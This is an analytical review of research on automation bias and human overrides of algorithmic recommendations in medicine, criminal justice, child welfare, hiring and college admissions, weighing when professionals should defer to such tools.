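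Language models give doctors an argument along with an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a program that searches medical texts and cites them. The doctors judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

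The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, and doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They were far from deferring blindly, but whether they kept a correct answer depended heavily on CORA's citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

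The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so plausible citations for wrong answers may be more common on questions that are already hard. Still, the doctors who deferred to the AI had looked at its sources and found them convincing, so a rule requiring doctors to check an AI's references would not have helped.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials that found more benefit. Doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions in a 2025 trial, though they took longer, and AI improved doctors' diagnoses in a 2026 trial. Doctors working with the AI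 did not automatically beat the AI working alone in either trial.

### Anchoring, search and trust

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number just seen and adjust it too little. About half of the Green and Chen participants who described their method said they had used the tool's score as a baseline. Over a third said they had made their own judgment first and then considered the score, and the two groups were equally accurate. Anchoring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although this doesn't prove that the order is irrelevant, since participants chose their own method.

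Another explanation is that people check less carefully when a machine is also checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency about automated systems and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Direct support comes from the screening experiment, in which eye trackers showed that readers looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had missed, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

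Searching less is not always a mistake, though. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested a commercially approved system on 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and found that radiologists were more accurate with it. HealthManagement's *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that the radiologists also examined less of each breast, while taking about as long over each case. They focused on the areas the system flagged, which helps as long as it flags the right ones.

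The third explanation is trust built on a good record, and the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to create that trust. Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who came to trust a system might "start mindlessly following" its results, as quoted in Health Imaging. But a good record is also the best reason to rely on a tool, so trust is a problem only when people extend it to cases the record doesn't cover, or when it replaces the check that an institution is counting on.

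Someone who changes her answer after seeing an algorithm's recommendation may have learned something or may have just deferred to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why their ratings or confidence changed. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Changing a rating because of an overlooked finding is compatible with independent judgment on any view of the duty, because the trainee went back to the image and saw the finding for herself.

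People may be swayed by a recommendation about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, credited either to an AI or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. If the source matters little, the courts that worried about judges copying a lawyer's draft were facing much the same weakness.

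### Loss of unaided skill

People who work with a tool for long enough may become worse at judging without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using software that marks possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, but they still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

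Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%) before AI assistance was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the whole fall is real, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found three months earlier.

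The doctors may not have become worse at unaided procedures after the software arrived. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the people who had unaided procedures afterwards may have differed from those who had them before. The season or other changes at the centres could also have affected the results. Even if the doctors did get worse, they may have been paying less attention, in which case they could recover quickly. Sánchez looked for other direct evidence of skill loss among doctors using AI and found none that met the review's criteria.

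The software does help while it is on. In a separate trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients are therefore probably better off when it is used, but may be worse off when a doctor who has become used to it has to work without it. This matters for the duty of independent judgment because a doctor's power to overrule the software is less useful if she can no longer tell when it is wrong.

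### What reduces the effect

A judge or doctor who decides before seeing the recommendation cannot anchor on it in that first decision. But she can still abandon a correct answer afterwards, as doctors did in 17 of the 48 CORA decisions. Chanda and colleagues had every doctor answer first, so their study can't show whether doctors would have done worse if they had seen CORA's answer from the start.

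Pathologists deferred to AI advice less often in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which asked experts to estimate whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The paper reports the 38 wrong switches as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong and disagreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

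The 2026 diagnostic trial in *AI Consilium* tested both orders, with the AI giving either the first opinion or the second, and doctors did better in both than with conventional resources. Doctors therefore still seem to benefit from AI when they decide first. The clearest advantage of deciding first is still that it leaves a record of the person's own view.

Other designs force people to think before they can accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these on 199 people recruited online. One made participants decide before seeing the AI's answer, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than displaying an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

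Explanations are a popular remedy with a poor record. A study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. More agreement helps when the diagnosis is right, but it can hurt when the diagnosis is wrong, because the CORA results suggest that a doctor may find a plausible source more persuasive than her own correct answer. An explanation is more useful if it gives her something she can check easily and independently, such as a mark on an artery.

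Training does not remove the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received ordinary suggestions from a language model, while others received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

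According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch has suggested showing users how confident a system is in each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability could easily backfire, because a doctor who fears blame for overriding the software has more reason to follow it. To avoid this, doctors would need to be accountable for how they reach a decision, whichever way they decide.

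AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a fuller set of safeguards, including an unaided first read, a written first impression, and training on cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. The proposal came out of an experiment with six breast radiologists, who did their unaided readings at least a month before the assisted ones, so the experiment did not test whether an unaided first read in the same sitting keeps radiologists from being misled. Training on disagreements is promising because it would teach radiologists where a particular tool fails. General warnings don't do that, and the participants who saw graphical warnings about bail predictions became suspicious of the wrong predictions.

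### From the laboratory to the clinic

Researchers include many errors in these experiments so that they can study how people respond to them. Suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 later mammograms, and the faulty language model erred in half of its cases. Tools in clinical use are wrong much less often. The experiments could therefore make people's judgment look worse than it is, because they concentrate on the cases where people do worst. They could also make it look better, because a reader who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than one who sees a few a month. Most participants also worked for only one session, and their mistakes could not harm a patient or defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges in real courts show little sign of relying too much on risk scores.

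The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead professionals, but the amount of harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose radiologists screen a group of women who have 1,000 cancers in total, and the AI misses 50. If prompts lower detection of those 50 by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment, the radiologists will miss 16 cancers they would have found alone. To offset that loss, they need to find only 16 more of the other 950, a gain of less than two percentage points.

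A large Swedish trial suggests that a good system can do better than that. Sánchez reports that among nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two people read each image. Cancers found between screenings were no more common, and the reading work fell by 44%. The trial tested the screening process as a whole and did not measure how independently anyone judged. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a system for its results, but it should not assume that its radiologists will catch the cancers the system misses, because radiologists in the British experiment stopped looking for such cancers.

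## What decision-makers do in practice, and whether their overrides help

Participants in laboratory studies know they are being studied, and they have no backlog, supervisor or election to worry about. Field studies show how professionals use these tools at work. In some workplaces they override the tool in fewer than one case in a hundred, and in others they reject most of its recommendations. It is harder to find out whether the overrides help, because a decision often prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that would test it. If a bail judge jails a man whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court.

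### Tools that people ignore

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the creation of a sentencing tool, which took effect in July 2020 (Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, *Risk Assessment*). The tool prompts judges to get fuller reports on some offenders. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties about it. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. One judge did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Pruss reports that the commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentencing.

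Distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. Most of the judges supported using risk tools somewhere in criminal justice, and over half wanted different information at sentencing than this tool provided. But each had settled into ordering reports always, only in serious cases, or almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep people in jail that long "because some computer program said so."

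Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues were, so real use may be even lower. None of them was rubber-stamping the tool. But a judge who has never noticed its prompt to find out more about a defendant hasn't overridden it either, since she never considered whether she needed to know more. The strict view requires her to assess him, and the prompt could help her do that. She has a good defence if she knows that the report would add nothing and would keep him in jail for two months, but a poor one if she doesn't know the prompt exists.

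A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed their practice sharply at first, then drifted back towards their old habits over the next few years. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warned in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them."

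Doctors dismiss drug-safety alerts even more readily. Hospital software warns doctors when, for instance, a new prescription may interact badly with a drug the patient already takes. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, depending on the study.

### Tools that people rarely contradict

Prison staff in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or break the terms of a release. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's rating in only 3.2% of cases.

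Clerks in Polish job centres overrode algorithmic recommendations even less often. From 2014, a computer program sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

High accuracy by both the tool and the clerks is unlikely to explain how often they agreed in Poland. A short computerised interview probably did not place 994 of every thousand people so well that a careful clerk would have changed nothing. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, by comparison, expected its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS about one time in ten.

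A change to the tool that advised American immigration officers on whether to detain people came close to testing what happens when a tool's recommendation is reversed. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and their supervisors offset even this small change by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. If the officers had been relying mainly on their own view of each person, they should have begun to disagree with the tool far more often.

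### Why the rates differ

Two studies described below fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of recommendations. In Virginia, a tool identifies low-risk nonviolent offenders whom judges might divert from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

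| Recommendation | How often people departed from it |
|---|---|
| Drug-safety alerts | 49% to 96% |
| Virginia: divert a low-risk offender | more than 50% |
| Mid-Atlantic city: detain before trial | 54% |
| Mid-Atlantic city: release before trial | 12% |
| Catalonia: prisoner's risk rating | 3.2% |
| Poland: unemployed person's profile | 0.58% |

These recommendations differ too much for the table to rank independence, but it does suggest why people follow some tools and not others. Heavy workloads make people choose whichever response takes less effort, which isn't always deferring to the tool. A Polish clerk saved time by accepting the profile, whereas a doctor can dismiss an alert with a click but may have to find another drug if she follows it. In Pennsylvania, following the prompt meant more work for the probation department and a delay for the court.

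Rules about justification also affect how often people override a recommendation. Polish clerks had to justify changing a profile, and observers of the system blamed the low rate of changes partly on lack of time and fear of supervisors. The mid-Atlantic bail judges could override for any reason. A hospital or court that wants people to consider both accepting and overriding a recommendation should make the two about equally easy. The FSMB's advice to record reasons either way partly does this.

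Concern about blame can also make judges more lenient as well as harsher. Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, an account of the research written for the Minneapolis Fed, McKay (2025) explains that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the risk predictions had not changed. Because the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, Albright suggests that the recommendation protected them from blame if a release went wrong.

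Elections seem to have the opposite effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often released defendants missed court or were arrested changed little. One would expect this from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, since a mistaken release hurts a judge more personally when voters are watching.

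Both findings support the critics who blame institutions, because the same judge can defer to the algorithm or resist it depending on what her court recommends and when she faces voters, even if her understanding of the duty stays the same. Overall, though, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Bail judges who override

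The mid-Atlantic study is the most direct test of whether overrides help. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, so the researchers could measure the judges' decisions against a single aim.

A judge may override a tool because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues isolated that skill by comparing each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested with how many would have done so if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

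Some of those 80 low scorers will be people she jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Depending on whether the researchers assumed that all jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed this range by comparing judges, since the court assigned cases more or less at random and each judge saw a similar mix of people. Suppose three judges release 85%, 90% and 97% of the defendants below a certain score, and the misconduct rate among those released rises slightly with the release rate. The researchers could extend that trend to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. The method depends on the trend continuing, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

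On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, that is roughly 750 additional cases of misconduct over the period. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a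 case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other people with low scores.

This is the best field evidence for the claim that a professional should follow a more accurate tool. A judge in that city who didn't know which group she belonged to would have done better, on average, to follow the tool. She could not easily have found out, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably.

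Defenders of the strict view can fairly object that these judges assessed little for themselves. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study is therefore strong evidence against hasty overrides based on a written report, but weaker evidence against overrides by a judge who has questioned a defendant about his missed court dates and checked his answers. It also gives a court some reason to train its judges before forbidding them to disagree with the algorithm, since the best judges used facts that others could learn to look for.

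### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran an experiment in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, in a random selection of cases. At the first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), used preliminary data and found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. It found tentative evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men rated as risky.

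A later paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), asked whether the score made decisions more accurate. Random assignment gets around part of the problem of unobserved conduct. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. Judges without the score give signature bonds to 700 defendants who then behave well, while judges with the score give them to 690 such defendants. The judges with the score have therefore demanded cash unnecessarily from ten more people, however many in each group would have behaved well.

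By this kind of comparison, the score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. The researchers also examined what would have happened if the court had always followed the score's recommendations. Randomisation helps less with this question, because judges in both groups demanded cash from some people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond. So they could calculate only a range of possible results, but the recommendations alone generally did worse than the judges.

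That seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic findings, but the two studies measured different things, as well as covering different places and tools. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the tool ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison also tested the tool's cut-off, the point at which it stops recommending a signature bond. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The first analysis had already suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless the county gave great weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

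The evidence from Dane County therefore supports limited deference. A judge could accept the score as a forecast but decide for herself how much risk justifies cash bail. Anyone who argues that she must also follow the recommendation needs evidence that its cut-off is right, and the Dane County evidence suggested that it was wrong.

### Virginia judges with another aim

Overrides in sentencing are harder to evaluate because judges legitimately care about more than risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail and prison, but judges kept the final say. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion, who should be nearly identical in other respects. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their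 sentences were about 23% shorter.

The scores clearly affected sentences but didn't bring the hoped-for benefits. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after Virginia introduced the assessment. Low scorers got less time and high scorers got more, so total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

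Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool counted it heavily against them. Judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. The working paper's estimates show how much difference their discretion made to people under 23, compared with older defendants:

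| | Actual effect of introducing the tool | Simulated effect of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

The second column is simulated because judges never complied fully. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Reoffending is also an awkward measure of success here, because people in prison can't commit crimes outside it, so longer sentences can temporarily lower measured reoffending.

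Many of these departures should not be counted as errors of prediction, because a judge may agree that a nineteen-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison is more than he deserves. This favours the view that a judge still has a decision to make after seeing a forecast. It is also a good reason for the rule in Loomis that courts may not use risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be.

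Discretion did not always work so well. In the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences became harsher for Black defendants relative to white ones, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants. Judges also differed greatly in how they used the tool. *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's study of Virginia, describes some judges who used the assessments and others who did not. When a defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case, it is hard to defend every departure from the tool's recommendation as a considered view of what the defendant deserves.

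### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child-welfare hotline see a score estimating the risk to the child and then decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a software fault caused some scores to be displayed incorrectly. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions in cases where the displayed score was correct and cases where it was wrong.

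*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study and reports that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The workers didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that the score did not fit the caller's account or the family's records. They had access to much of the information they needed to make their own assessment, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may have nothing else to warn her that the software has missed it too. The county had also introduced the tool fairly recently, and many workers had probably learned to screen calls without it.

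This study comes closest to showing that human review works as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the workers' decisions were better for the children, because its benchmark was the corrected score, which is itself only an estimate. If a worker closes a case and nobody calls again, the child may be safe or the harm may be hidden. When the county removes a child after a worker opens a case, nobody can observe what would have happened at home.

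A second study of the same hotline, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Many people would count that as an improvement, though it doesn't show which individual decisions were right. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, widened the racial disparity by overriding lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

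### Doctors and hiring managers

The largest body of evidence on clinical overrides concerns drug-safety alerts. In a 2014 study of American outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 53% of more than 150,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. A doctor's overrides of a yes-or-no tool help only if more than half of them are right, and this share is barely above half.

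The average combines very different results for different types of alert. Reviewers approved 92% of overrides of allergy warnings, many of which concern old or doubtful records, but only 12% of overrides of recommendations for patients with poor kidney function. Forbidding all overrides would block many sensible decisions, but trusting doctors on everything would let some dangerous prescriptions through. A hospital would do better to remove the useless allergy warnings and make the kidney warnings harder to dismiss. The reviewers judged from patients' records whether an override was reasonable, so their approval doesn't show that the patient did well.

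Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of doctors who depart from treatment guidelines. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners. They found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment could not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they know when it is safe to ignore them.

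These findings are compatible, since a doctor probably knows far more about her own mother than about the twentieth patient of the day. But the first finding covers only what is measurable. A doctor may have withheld a blood thinner because her patient kept falling, and if nobody recorded the falls, her decision will look arbitrary to a researcher. Unrecorded facts are unlikely to justify all the departures, since doctors with such good reasons should have produced better results. Anyone who wants doctors to remain free to depart from guidelines should at least want them to record their reasons.

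Employers face a similar problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied companies that gave applicants a test and let managers overrule the result. Managers who overruled it more often than others made worse hires. Their hires should have been better if they had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge.

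A recent study of university advisers is more encouraging. Kara Schechtman and colleagues (2025) examined a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to help them decide which students to support. They estimated that advisers had plausibly used information the algorithm lacked when choosing about two-thirds of their interventions. An adviser risks less than a bail judge when she departs from the software, since a mistaken offer of help usually leads only to an unnecessary meeting.

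### A field experiment in college admissions

Lee and colleagues tested whether experienced people follow a score when it varies for arbitrary reasons. A highly selective American university was using software to predict each applicant's chance of admission and show it to admissions officers as a score from 1 to 10. For the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers built two versions of the software that were about equally accurate but trained on slightly different past records. They randomly chose which version's score the officers would see for each of 19,545 applications.

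The two versions gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%, and chance determined whether officers saw the higher or lower score. Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. The estimated effect did not grow consistently with the gap between the two scores.

The officers were evidently not copying the score. But the result doesn't quite show that the score had no influence, because only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores were admitted. The data can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter.

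Nobody can say who truly deserved a place, but the researchers needed to know only whether the officers would have decided the same application differently if it had a different score. Unobserved outcomes were therefore not a problem, and the method is also useful for sentencing and other decisions without an agreed correct result. A court with two equally good risk tools could use it to find out how much its judges depend on the score, without deliberately giving anyone a worse assessment.

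The university's process probably made independent judgment easier. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject. No score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. Lee and colleagues did not vary these conditions, so they can't say which of them mattered. They also can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or gave it weight but ignored small differences between scores.

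The findings are good evidence against the view that people who have seen a score can no longer judge for themselves. They also fit the institutional critics' argument, since these officers were short of time but had plenty of other information about each applicant, and their university accepted that they would use discretion. The findings do not support the claim that professionals ought to defer, because the software was predicting what the university's own officers would decide, and its predictions were no better than their judgments.
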